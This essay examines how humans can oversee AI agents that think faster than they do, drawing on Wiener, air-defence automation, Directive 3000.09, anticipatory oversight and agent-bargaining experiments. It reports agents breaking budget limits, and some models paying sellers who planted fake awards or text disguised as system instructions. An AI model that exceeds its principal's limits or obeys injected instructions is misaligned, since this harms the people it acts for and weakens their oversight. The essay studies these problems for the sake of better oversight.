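# How slow biological humans might keep pace with fast digital minds

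## What it takes to keep pace with a faster mind

Biological humans, who think with living brains at ordinary speed, may come to share work, markets and politics with digital minds, which run on computers. Some of these minds would be AI systems. Others might be emulations, which are computer models of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Emulations do not exist, but there are already AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment account.

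A computer can run the same program faster on better hardware, but nobody knows how to do anything similar for a living brain. Digital minds may therefore come to think faster than biological humans, perhaps much faster. The speed ratio is the amount of thinking time a digital mind gets for each unit of a biological human's time. At a ratio of 1,000, a digital mind gets about 2.7 years of thinking time in one day.

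### The arithmetic of waiting

A quick human reaction, such as pressing a pedal when a light changes, takes about 0.2 seconds. For a digital mind running 1,000 times faster than a human, that would last 200 seconds, or 3.3 minutes, which is enough time to draft a short letter. If a person took three days to answer its email, the wait would feel like 3,000 days, or 8.2 years. People sometimes go ahead with a project because a colleague takes two weeks to reply, so a mind facing much longer waits would probably seldom stop to ask.

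| What the person does | Ratio of 10 | Ratio of 1,000 | Ratio of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts (0.2 seconds) | 2 seconds | 3.3 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Thinks something over (10 minutes) | 1.7 hours | 6.9 days | 19 years |
| Sleeps (8 hours) | 3.3 days | 11 months | 913 years |
| Replies after three days | 30 days | 8.2 years | 8,200 years |

The speed ratio applies only to thinking. Thinking faster does not make a ship cross the ocean sooner or concrete set faster. At a ratio of 1,000, a two-day parcel delivery lasts five and a half years in the digital mind's time. People should therefore lose the least ground in physical work and the most in work done entirely on computers, such as software development or bargaining by message.

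The speed ratio for a brain emulation is the number of seconds of brain activity it simulates per second, whatever the maximum turns out to be. An AI system has no equivalent measure, and the closest available substitute is how fast it writes.

### How fast AI models write

AI models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI estimates that an English token is about three-quarters of a word. In August 2026, it announced a faster way to run its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which produces up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard rate (*Previewing Ultrafast mode*, 2026). That is up to about 560 words a second, or nearly 34,000 a minute.

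The average adult reads about 238 words of English non-fiction a minute, according to *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2024), which pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and found that most adults read between 175 and 300. The model thus writes about 140 times faster than the average adult reads. A person would need two hours and twenty minutes to read one minute of its output, and more than seventeen eight-hour working days to read one hour of it.

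Training people to read faster would not help much. The eye takes in text during brief stops of 200 to 250 milliseconds, and each stop yields only seven or eight clear letters. Speed-reading courses do not remove this limit. Brysbaert cites a 2016 review that explained why nobody reads more than 1,000 words a minute without a severe loss of understanding. Even scanning a page for particular words reaches only about 650 words a minute, according to an older estimate by the reading researcher Ronald Carver, which still leaves a gap of about fifty to one. Reading rates are also close to the fastest speech people can follow, which suggests that the limit is how fast people understand language, and that a better screen or a recorded voice would not raise it.

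The 750-token figure is the maximum the company quotes for its own product, in a preview open to selected customers. Everyday speeds are lower. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a leading model of summer 2026. That is about ten times human reading speed, and a fast mode runs at roughly 2.5 times the ordinary rate. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) claims more than 1,000 tokens a second for a very large model, or about 190 times reading speed.

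None of these numbers is the speed ratio itself. Some of the tokens are internal reasoning that the user never sees, and the number of tokens per thought varies. A model may write pages to reach something an expert sees at a glance, or the reverse. Time on whole tasks gives a different picture. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well models operate a computer, OpenAI estimates that GPT-6 Astra needs about 40 minutes per task and GPT-5.6 Sol about 75. Presumably much of that time is spent waiting for pages to load and programs to respond, which faster writing would not shorten.

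A model can also use extra speed to consider more possibilities. Xiaomi describes a model that uses its extra tokens to run dozens of lines of reasoning in parallel and check them against each other. The answer comes no sooner but may be more likely to be right. Copying an AI agent has a similar effect. A thousand copies at human speed do as much work in a day as one agent at 1,000 times human speed. A person has time to interrupt any one of the copies, but not to watch them all.

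### Wiener's argument about speed and control

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) argued that people could lose control of their machines through slowness alone. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had written the founding book of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He was answering the popular view that a machine can produce only what its makers put into it, so people can step in at any time and change what it does.

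Wiener's counterexample was a checkers program that adjusted its own strategy using the record of past games. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener granted that people can perhaps understand any machine they make, sooner or later. But even a machine no cleverer than its operator can finish a task before the operator has worked out how it was doing it, and then even sound criticism of the machine comes too late to matter.

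Wiener wrote that human action is feedback action, in which a person does something, perceives the result and corrects. To control a machine, a person therefore needs to know when to intervene as well as have the power to do so. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles and motor nerves are sound but who cannot stand up because the body sends no signals about its position. Someone with an off switch has the same problem if they learn too late what the machine is doing.

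From this Wiener drew his conclusion. If people use a machine that they cannot usefully interrupt, because it acts so fast and so irrevocably that the information arrives after the deed, then they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they really want, "and not merely a colorful imitation of it". He had a horror story by W. W. Jacobs in mind, *The Monkey's Paw*. A man wishes on a talisman for £200 and gets it, as compensation for the death of his son in a factory accident. (Wiener's other analogy, the clever slave who ends up directing a duller master, is about intelligence more than speed.)

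The conclusion holds only where the action is both fast and impossible to undo, and Wiener's own examples show that "fast" is relative. In one, a bottle factory is programmed for maximum output, and its owner goes bankrupt on unsalable stock before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory does not run at electronic speed, but the owner fails because his information reaches him even more slowly. Keeping pace therefore depends on whether the time a person needs to notice, understand, decide and act is shorter than the time left before nobody can repair the harm.

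Whether a user can stop an AI agent's mistake in time can depend on how much faster the agent thinks. In an invented but reasonable example, an agent is heading towards a mistake that will take it a week of its own thinking time to complete, and it sends its user a 500-word report at the start. The user opens the report at once, reads it in about two minutes and thinks for ten before objecting. If the agent thinks 100 times faster than the user, its week lasts an hour and forty minutes of the user's time, so the objection arrives well before the mistake is complete. If it thinks 1,000 times faster, its week lasts ten minutes, and the objection arrives two minutes too late. Above a ratio of about 840, the user can't object in time, even though they are just as attentive and have the same right to object.

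Wiener's remedy asks people to state in full, beforehand, what they want, but people often find out what they want by seeing what they get. The owner of the bottle factory wanted bottles, but only up to a point that he had never had reason to specify. Wiener saw this at least in part, since he warned that a joint enterprise will go badly wherever the partners' communication about its purpose is incomplete. If that communication is always somewhat incomplete, getting the purpose right at the start can reduce the need for later correction but not remove it, and the slow side still needs some way to keep up.

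### Four routes

One way to keep pace is to delegate to a fast system that decides or acts on a person's behalf without asking about each step. The person is then called the principal. For example, a company's AI agent might negotiate a price with another company's AI agent.

Another way to keep pace is to summarise. Events go ahead at full speed while a fast system condenses them into something a person can read, and the person still makes the decisions. According to OpenAI, its own engineers work this way during outages, with the model reading logs, putting together what colleagues have said and helping to prepare a repair, while the engineers remain responsible for judgment and for deploying it. At a reading speed of 238 words a minute, though, the summary has to leave out nearly everything, and the person or system that writes it chooses what to omit.

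A person could also, in principle, upload by having their brain scanned and running the resulting emulation at a higher speed. Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* argues that such a digital person could run at different speeds and do most work that people do remotely. Neuroscience is nowhere near making this possible, according to the essay, though its author bets that it will happen eventually. If digital people did exist, the author expects that their numbers and speed would make them the dominant political and military players, and that they would probably decide what the lives of biological humans were like.

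The last route is to slow the digital mind, for instance by requiring an AI system to wait for a person's consent or by limiting how fast it may run. Uploading and slowing are both forms of speed-matching, which means bringing two minds to the same speed by speeding one up or slowing the other down. Delegating and summarising leave the speed gap in place and try to make it harmless.

### Three tests of agency

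A route may leave a person in charge, or it may leave only the formal signs of being in charge, such as a signature, a dashboard or a stop button. To tell the difference, it helps to ask whether the person set the aim, whether they can find out if the delegate is following it, and whether they can change course before it is too late. The first question corresponds to Wiener's point about purpose, and the other two correspond to information and correction, the two halves of his feedback loop.

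A power of attorney, a document that authorises someone to act in another person's name, shows how the three tests work at ordinary speed. Suppose a woman who lives abroad wants to sell her late mother's flat. She gives a lawyer power of attorney and tells him to accept nothing under a certain price and to prefer a buyer who will keep the tenant. He forwards each offer as it comes in, and she can revoke the power at any time until he signs the contract of sale. She passes all three tests without ever meeting a buyer or reading a draft. Agency does not require her to take every step herself, or even to know about each one.

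Small changes spoil the arrangement. If she signs a general power of attorney because it was in a pile of forms, and the lawyer decides that selling is sensible, she fails the first test, however conscientiously he reports to her. If he writes once a quarter and the sale takes six weeks, she fails the second test. In practice she also fails the third, since her right to revoke is of little use if she doesn't know there is anything to stop. The second test comes before the third because timely information at least helps her choose a better lawyer next time, even if she can't act on it now, whereas a power to stop things is useless to her without information.

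Many legal systems also let people sign a power of attorney that stays in force after they lose the capacity to decide for themselves. Once that happens, they can neither follow what the attorney does nor stop it, so the outcome depends on the aim they set beforehand and the attorney's loyalty to it. This is the human arrangement closest to Wiener's uninterruptible machine. People accept it, usually because the alternative is to have no say at all, and the law commonly holds the attorney to duties that a court can enforce.

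Now suppose the woman's lawyer and the buyer's lawyer both think a thousand times faster than she does. Her instructions are as clear as before, and her lawyer still reports every offer. While she sleeps for eight hours, the two lawyers have the equivalent of eleven months to bargain, and at breakfast she finds two hundred messages and a signed contract. She had the right to revoke her lawyer's authority all night, but she was asleep. If the final contract required her own signature, the arrangement would pass the third test again, but both lawyers would have to wait what feels to them like most of a year for her to wake up.

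## Air-defence weapons that act faster than their crews can decide

Armed forces faced a version of the sleeping client's problem decades ago. A missile can reach a ship or base before the people there have identified it, so armed forces let computers fire on incoming missiles within limits that people set beforehand. Air defence is an early example of delegating to a system that acts faster than its principal, and it has led to both accidents and written rules.

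### Seconds to decide

By a rough calculation, a ship's crew may have less than two minutes to respond to a low-flying missile. The curve of the earth hides the missile until it comes over the horizon. A radar mounted 20 metres above the sea first picks up a missile flying 5 metres above the waves when it is about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, the missile arrives 93 seconds later. At 680 metres a second, it takes 41 seconds.

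The crew can't use all of that time. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 kilometres away, and its own interceptor takes six seconds to fly that far. The crew then has to fire within 71 seconds of first seeing the slower missile, or within 28 seconds of seeing the faster one. In 28 seconds, an average adult reads about 110 words. The crew has to use those seconds to notice the object, rule out friendly and civilian aircraft, and choose a weapon. If four missiles arrive together and the crew needs 15 seconds for each, it needs a minute. It has that long against the slower missiles, but less than half that long against the faster ones.

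Air-defence systems therefore tend to have several operating modes. In a manual mode, the crew picks each target and fires. In a semi-automatic mode, the computer tracks objects and recommends shots but fires only when a person consents. In an automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets its criteria unless a person stops it. The modes differ most when the crew does nothing, perhaps because two officers disagree about what is on the screen. In the first two modes the ship then holds its fire and could be hit if the object is a missile, while in automatic mode it fires and could kill everyone on board if the object is an airliner.

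Officers who use automatic mode make most of the decisions in advance. They choose the zone in which the system may fire, the kinds of target it may fire at (for example, objects approaching the ship at missile speed) and the periods when automatic mode is on. A captain might leave it off in a strait that airliners cross every hour and turn it on after a warning of an attack. The officers can take hours over these choices, although each engagement lasts seconds. They clearly set the aim, and they can usually see what the system is doing. They are weakest on the third test of agency, since they may not recognise a mistake until the interceptor has hit something.

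### Two mistaken shootings

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot batteries, ground-based systems for shooting down aircraft and missiles, destroyed a British Tornado jet and an American F/A-18, killing everyone aboard. The Patriot system had mistaken the planes for enemy missiles, and its crews had very little time to find the error. Even if officers choose carefully which kinds of target the system may attack, that choice does not protect an aircraft that the system misidentifies.

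People can make the same kind of mistake without a machine causing it. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner, over the Persian Gulf, killing everyone on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and its crew mistook the airliner for an attacking fighter. The captain gave the order to fire, so a rule requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the passengers.

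Requiring human consent also does less than it seems to when the person trusts the machine too readily, a tendency researchers call automation bias. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a column from the Financial Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. They had more direct evidence of the danger than a radar operator usually has. The column also says that military AI can greatly increase the number of potential targets while cutting the time for each decision from hours to minutes or seconds. In those conditions, semi-automatic mode may differ little from automatic mode in practice, even though a person must still give consent.

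Training can reduce the problem. According to the same column, airlines learned from accidents to teach pilots how each mode of their automation works and can fail, and to have them fly by hand occasionally to keep their skills. But airline pilots often have minutes to use those skills, and a crew facing a fast missile doesn't.

### Meaningful human control

If a person's approval is not enough to put a weapon under control, some other standard is needed. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one they call meaningful human control, which has two conditions, tracking and tracing. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) sets out both conditions in relation to AI agents.

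Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, so that it would have behaved differently had those reasons been different. An air-defence crew's reason for firing is that an object is a hostile missile, so the system tracks that reason only if it would have held fire on a friendly jet. The Patriot batteries failed this condition in 2003. Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and is suitably placed to bear moral responsibility for what it does.

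Neither condition requires a person to approve each shot. An automatic weapon could meet both if it reliably told missiles from airliners and its officers understood its limits. A person's approval also doesn't guarantee that both are met. The captain of the Vincennes ordered his ship to fire, but his order rested on a false belief, so the result did not track the reason that mattered, which was to fire only at attackers.

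Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio distinguish proximal reasons, which bear on the next step, from distal ones, such as plans, values and the norms of an institution. A self-driving car may brake and give way whenever it should, yet ignore its owner's plan to get home safely rather than quickly. For a warship, the proximal reason is to destroy an incoming object before it arrives. The distal reasons include keeping the crew alive, sparing bystanders and not starting a war by accident. A system that responds well only to the proximal reason can hit every target and still fail to serve the distal ones.

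Meaningful human control overlaps with the three tests of agency but puts less weight on the power to step in. That makes it useful for actions that nobody can interrupt, where control depends on preparation. But the tracing condition is hard to meet in practice, because the engineers who understand how the software classifies targets are not at the battery, and the operator there may know only what the screen shows.

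The operator may still get the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position the moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In a 2019 paper quoted by The Straits Times, she wrote that a person in a complex automated system may become, by accident or by design, a component that takes the brunt of the moral and legal responsibility when the whole system malfunctions. A lieutenant who had 28 seconds to overrule a computer is easy to name in a report, but the decision to give lieutenants 28 seconds may have been made by dozens of people over many years. A person in a crumple zone is formally in charge but fails the tests that matter. The arrangement also discourages repairs, because disciplining one operator leaves the next with the same screen and the same 28 seconds.

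### The American rule on human judgment

The central requirement of the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), is that weapons be designed to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" by the people who command and operate them. An officer can exercise that judgment when deciding to switch a system on. Neither the 2023 directive nor the version it replaced requires a human to approve every engagement, though many people have read the policy that way. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defence against drones at the Pentagon, said that the earlier version did require such approval. He was wrong, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.

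The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons whose operators can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The standard example is an air-defence system in automatic mode with an attentive crew. The quoted phrase is close to the third test of agency.

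Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed bases, or crewed vehicles and ships, against time-critical attacks, which are very fast, or saturation attacks, which involve more missiles than the defence can handle one by one. The exemption covers only local defence, and the weapons may target only equipment, not people. A similar exemption covers weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles.

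The exempt systems still have to meet the directive's other requirements. Designers must test them against opponents who adapt, and must give trained operators a display they can readily understand and clear procedures for turning functions on and off. A system must complete its engagement within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. In effect, the Pentagon accepts that a crew may have no time to judge each missile, and instead asks for human judgment about the limits of the engagement.

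Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of autonomous weapons, and to the difficulty of holding anyone accountable for them. The directive requires "appropriate" human judgment but sets no minimum amount of judgment or time. However, a minimum long enough for real deliberation would rule out defending a ship against a fast missile.

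The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and yearly reviews after that, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The update was due in early September, but there seems to have been no public announcement of a new version by early October, so the 2023 text is the latest available. The order for the update asks for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities", but does not repeat the phrase about human judgment. Elsewhere the memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. This combines the second and third tests of agency but does not specify how fast the correction must be.

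Congress may add its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons, some of which a Senate panel has already approved (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, 2026). Whoever writes the next version will have to define its terms. A July 2026 article on the legal site Just Security said that people routinely confuse "semi-autonomous" with "operator-supervised", although only the first means that a person picked the target.

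### Oversight before the agent acts

Baum and colleagues extend this idea of early judgment from weapons to AI agents. They call the usual kind of supervision reactive, because a person responds to what the system has done or is about to do. They argue that reactive oversight creates a dilemma when an agent takes many small steps. There is little point in having an agent if a person checks every step, but if the person checks only overall patterns, the harm may be done before a pattern shows.

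Their example is an invented secretary agent that handles mail for the head of a research group. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, dealing with dozens of items an hour. Over one week, it turns down many requests from students. Each refusal is reasonable on its own, because the slot was taken or the request came at short notice. But students tend to ask at short notice, so together the refusals amount to neglecting her duty to supervise them, which she would never have approved. In another version, the agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, with a decent reason each time, until confidential work is circulating widely.

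The remedy is what Baum and colleagues call anticipatory oversight. Before the agent starts, the principal writes down a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes the agent should pursue, and which come first when they conflict;
- the limits on what it may do, including which tools, data and people it may deal with;
- the values and duties it should weigh where no rule settles the case;
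- the conditions under which it must stop and hand the matter to a person.

The third item explains why the principal has to state reasons as well as commands. A human secretary learns many of these reasons from years of office work, and a manager can ask whether the secretary understands why something matters. Baum and colleagues argue that the principal can't rely on either with an AI agent, and so has to state the reasons explicitly, in a form that the agent can follow and the principal can later inspect and revise. The research leader might write, for example, that students' requests deserve extra weight because supervising them is part of her job, and that unpublished work should stay within the group.

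Baum and colleagues do not expect anyone to get the agenda right the first time, because a reason that usually settles a matter can lose its force when a new fact appears. For instance, the secretary may normally decline requests from journalists, until one comes from an old collaborator who is writing for a newspaper. Their process is therefore a cycle in which the principal writes the agenda, the agent works under it, and the principal corrects it after examining the agent's logs and justifications. This tolerates mistakes better than Wiener's remedy of stating the purpose in full beforehand, because the principal can learn between rounds.

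It also gives the principal a clear share of the responsibility. Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must answer for what the agent does, even when she is not at fault, because she had the chance to take precautions beforehand. This is fairer than the moral crumple zone if she really had that chance. If she accepted a default agenda that she had no time to read, or that the agent's maker did not let her change, the same rule would make her a moral crumple zone too.

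Speed also makes the cycle harder to rely on. Suppose the research leader inspects the logs once a week. An agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than she does, and works without a break, has 19 years of thinking time between inspections. If it treats students badly, she can correct that the following Monday, though the students will have been somewhat worse off in the meantime, but she can't recall a manuscript from everyone who has read it. So the conditions for stopping matter most for actions that are hard to undo, and before taking one the agent must wait for her to decide at human speed.

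### From missiles to open-ended tasks

Several air-defence practices suit AI agents well. A user can limit what an agent may touch and for how long, just as officers limit a weapon's zone and hours. The directive requires a weapon to stop or seek operator input when it can't finish within its limits, which is the kind of escalation condition Baum and colleagues want in an agenda. Users could also choose a mode for each kind of task, so that an agent books train tickets automatically but needs consent to sign a lease.

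An air-defence system has a much narrower task than a general-purpose AI agent. A missile is a physical object with a measurable speed and direction, and the crew wants one thing done to it. Even so, the Patriot system confused aircraft with missiles. An instruction such as "handle my correspondence" has no comparable measurable sign of success or failure, and no sensor can detect that a well-phrased refusal was a mistake. This also makes agents harder to test. Engineers can fly many kinds of object past an air-defence system, but they can't list the situations that a general-purpose agent will meet.

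An engagement also ends quickly, and the crew can then turn automatic mode off, study the recordings and change the settings before the next attack. An agent that works continuously has no such pause unless its user builds one in.

The strongest reason for automatic firing is that waiting may kill the crew. Most of what people ask AI agents to do, such as replying to a student or buying office chairs, can wait until morning. The argument for letting those agents act without waiting for a person then has to rest on convenience, or on competition with others whose agents don't wait. Competition can be a real reason, but people create that pressure for each other and may be able to agree to reduce it, whereas a ship's crew can't slow an incoming missile.

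Some software faces attacks that unfold in seconds, so a network defender may have as good a case for automatic action as a ship's captain. Directive 3000.09 gives no guidance on this because it excludes autonomous and semi-autonomous cyber capabilities.

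## AI agents that bargain and buy on a person's behalf

Someone buying a second-hand bicycle can usually take a day to consider an offer, but companies are preparing for faster trade. Google has launched a protocol that lets AI agents talk to each other. With more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, it has also launched one that lets agents make payments (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, *Magentic Marketplace*, 2025). If agents on both sides can close a deal in seconds, a buyer who waits a day may find the bicycle already sold.

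### From a wish to a finished deal

Suppose a man needs a bicycle to get to work. He tells his agent that he wants a used folding bicycle and will pay at most $150. He leaves out some requirements because they seem obvious, such as working brakes, and others because he hasn't thought of them yet, such as whether the bicycle fits under his desk.

The agent then searches and haggles. When his instructions don't cover something, such as whether he would pay $20 more for a lighter frame, it has to guess, and he may never learn what it guessed. In a shop, a shop assistant could have seen him lift the heavy one and put it down again. Researchers are building AI models that predict a person's opinions, which might improve the guesses, but even with a good prediction the agent wouldn't know about a wish he hasn't formed.

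The agent then accepts an offer and pays, which binds him to a deal with a stranger based on an uncertain reading of his wishes. Finally, it reports, "Bought a folding bicycle for $140, collect on Saturday." This leaves out the eleven bicycles it passed over and the seller who would have taken $110, which he would need to know about to judge the deal.

### Project Deal

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tried out the whole sequence with real people and their own belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its San Francisco employees for a week-long classified-ads market. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for each person's agent and gave everyone a budget of $100. The agents then posted advertisements and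 haggled in Slack, the company's messaging system. They never went back to their owners, even to confirm a deal. (Anthropic adds that it doesn't think agents should work this way outside an experiment.)

The agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000, from more than 500 listed items. On a scale where 1 meant unfair to one side and 7 unfair to the other, participants rated the deals at about 4, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. It had inferred his taste correctly, but either lacked information about what he owned or didn't use it.

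Anthropic also ran a second experiment without telling the participants. It held the market four times in parallel, and people exchanged goods from only one of the runs. Every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, in that run and one other. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Many items sold in several runs, so Anthropic could compare prices for the same object. On average, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying. Each gap is about a fifth of the $12 median price. The same seller's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

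Opus users also completed about two more deals each. Anthropic warns that the price gaps may overstate Opus's bargaining skill, because the agents chose their own deals and Opus may have found better ones. But an agent that finds better deals is as useful to its user as one that bargains harder.

The participants seem not to have noticed the difference. They rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 and Haiku's at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked the Opus results higher and 11 the Haiku results. The ranking is weak evidence either way, since that split could easily come from chance or from a real but modest preference. The fairness ratings are stronger evidence. Participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered, whereas an ordinary seller would see only the $38.

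Telling a weak agent to bargain hard may not help either. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but almost entirely because they had set higher asking prices. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less. The agents did follow instructions. One participant asked his to talk like an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and it did so throughout. In this market, at least, owners could choose their agent's manner and limits, but its skill depended mostly on the model.

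The participants were volunteers trading cheap items with colleagues, and the company that ran the experiment sells the models. Strangers with money at stake might have prompted their agents more carefully and checked the results more closely.

### Stronger and weaker bargainers

*The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a larger simulation, suggests something similar about prices. Nine AI models bargained over real cars, electronic devices and properties, each playing both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with another model. Each buyer had one of five budgets, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost. The deal failed if the two sides had not agreed after 30 rounds.

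In tests by Zhu and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 bargained best overall and the much older GPT-3.5 worst. As sellers, most models earned nearly ten times GPT-3.5's total profit. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as seller, the best and worst buyers got discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart, but with GPT-3.5 as buyer, the choice of seller changed the discount by up to 14.9 points. If this holds in real markets, a shop gains more from a better agent than its customer does, and the shop can spread the agent's cost over many sales. Zhu and colleagues warn that access to stronger models could reinforce economic inequality, which matters for whether good delegates would preserve people's share of power.

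Some agents also broke their instructions. Buyers went over budget or paid more than the retail price, and sellers accepted less than the goods had cost them. An owner can guard against overspending with a payment card that declines any charge over the limit, since a limit in the instructions works only if the agent obeys it.

Agents that settle too early are harder to guard against. Zhu and colleagues told every buyer agent to get the lowest possible price, yet those with large budgets gave in sooner, and those with small budgets won bigger discounts on the same products. A man willing to pay $150 for a bicycle might therefore do better by telling his agent that he has only $120. But he would have to mislead his own agent to get what he wants, and the agent would pass up the perfect bicycle at $145.

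These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably make fewer such mistakes. A gap between stronger and weaker agents could still remain, because an agent's results depend on how capable it is relative to the agent it bargains with. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining over supply contracts, still finds that a model's capability determines how much of the possible gain its agents realise and how reliably they avoid contracts that leave their own side worse off than no deal.

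### A fast reply against a good one

In most real markets the buyer also has to choose among sellers, and the speed of a seller's reply can matter more than its quality. Bansal and colleagues, mostly at Microsoft, built a simulated market in which some agents act for customers and others for businesses. The customers want either a Mexican meal or a contractor, and the larger version of the market has 100 customers and 300 businesses. The customer's agent searches, asks questions, receives proposals and pays.

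The researchers score each purchase with a simple formula:

utility = value × fit − price

The value is what the customer would gain from having the need met, set at twice the average price of the items. Fit is 1 if the business supplies everything the customer asked for, and 0 if anything is missing. Suppose a customer wants a plate of flautas, worth $22 to her, at a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music. If the agent finds a place with both and pays $10, she gains $12. If it pays $10 at a place without live music, the formula counts the whole $10 as a loss, so an agent that doesn't check the details can do worse than one that buys nothing.

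When the agents were given the three best matches to choose from, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. The agents did worse when they had to search for themselves, and worse still when the list of results was longer. As the list grew from three to a hundred, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and by 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

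The agents also tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60 to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and almost never chose the third. Bansal and colleagues calculate that replying first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage, larger than any other competitive factor they measured gave. Even GPT-4.1, which compared offers most, picked the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13%.

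Taking the first offer doesn't hurt a customer if the offers are equally good, so the selection rates alone don't show that customers were harmed. The falling gains from longer lists are better evidence of harm. Bansal and colleagues suspect the two results are connected, because an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a poor offer first and accept it.

People who answer their own messages could lose work to competitors who use agents. A plumber who reads her messages between jobs may reply an hour after a rival's agent. In that hour, a customer's agent that thinks 1,000 times faster than she does could do about six weeks' worth of her thinking. She could charge less, do better work and still lose the job unless she has an agent of her own reply, which would leave her little choice about delegating.

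A marketplace could prevent this by holding all offers until a fixed time and then showing them together in random order. The wait might be an hour for a leaking tap and a week for a new kitchen. Customers could also tell their agents to collect three quotes before choosing, though Zhu and colleagues found agents going over budget, which suggests that some would not comply.

Dishonest sellers can exploit weak agents in other ways. When Bansal and colleagues let businesses add invented awards or text disguised as system instructions to their descriptions, some models often paid those businesses, in some cases every time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tricks, but it was also among the models most likely to take the first offer. The researchers conclude that agents should assist with important purchases and leave the decisions to people.

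### What people want to hand over

From April to July 2026, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 American adults for *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, asking how much of various tasks they would leave to an AI agent, from 0 (none of the task) to 4 (all of it). The survey covered 45 tasks in nine areas of life, and each person judged one task from each area, giving 2,601 answers.

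Respondents wanted to delegate the whole task in 15% of answers and none of it in 16%. They most wanted to delegate travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least wanted to delegate mental health and emotional support (1.51), where 32% of answers were "none". Opinions on personal finance were split, with 17% of answers favoring full delegation and 19% favoring none.

Trust in the agent was the strongest predictor of willingness to delegate. People were also more willing if they had already used AI for the task or expected to save money, and less willing if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Concern about privacy made no difference once the researchers accounted for the other factors. The survey measured trust and willingness at the same time, so it can't show which causes the other.

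Wheeler and colleagues describe what people want as bounded autonomy, in which the agent does much of the work while the person keeps the final say. One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". However, when respondents described in their own words how the AI should work, only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly asked to review, approve or override what it did. The question didn't ask about approval, so others may have taken it for granted. Still, the figure suggests that many people might not think to ask for a right of approval, and would get the maker's default setting.

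The median respondent would pay $5 a month for an agent to do a given task, and 30% of answers were zero. This suggests that if better bargaining costs more than that, many people will use a cheap agent to bargain with a company's expensive one. The evidence is limited, because the respondents were familiar with AI and were judging imaginary agents, and none of the 45 tasks was haggling over a price.

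### Agents that hire other agents

An agent may delegate parts of its job. The bicycle buyer's agent might hire a search agent, which might hire an agent to inspect photographs. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes how such chains could go wrong and proposes remedies, but doesn't test them.

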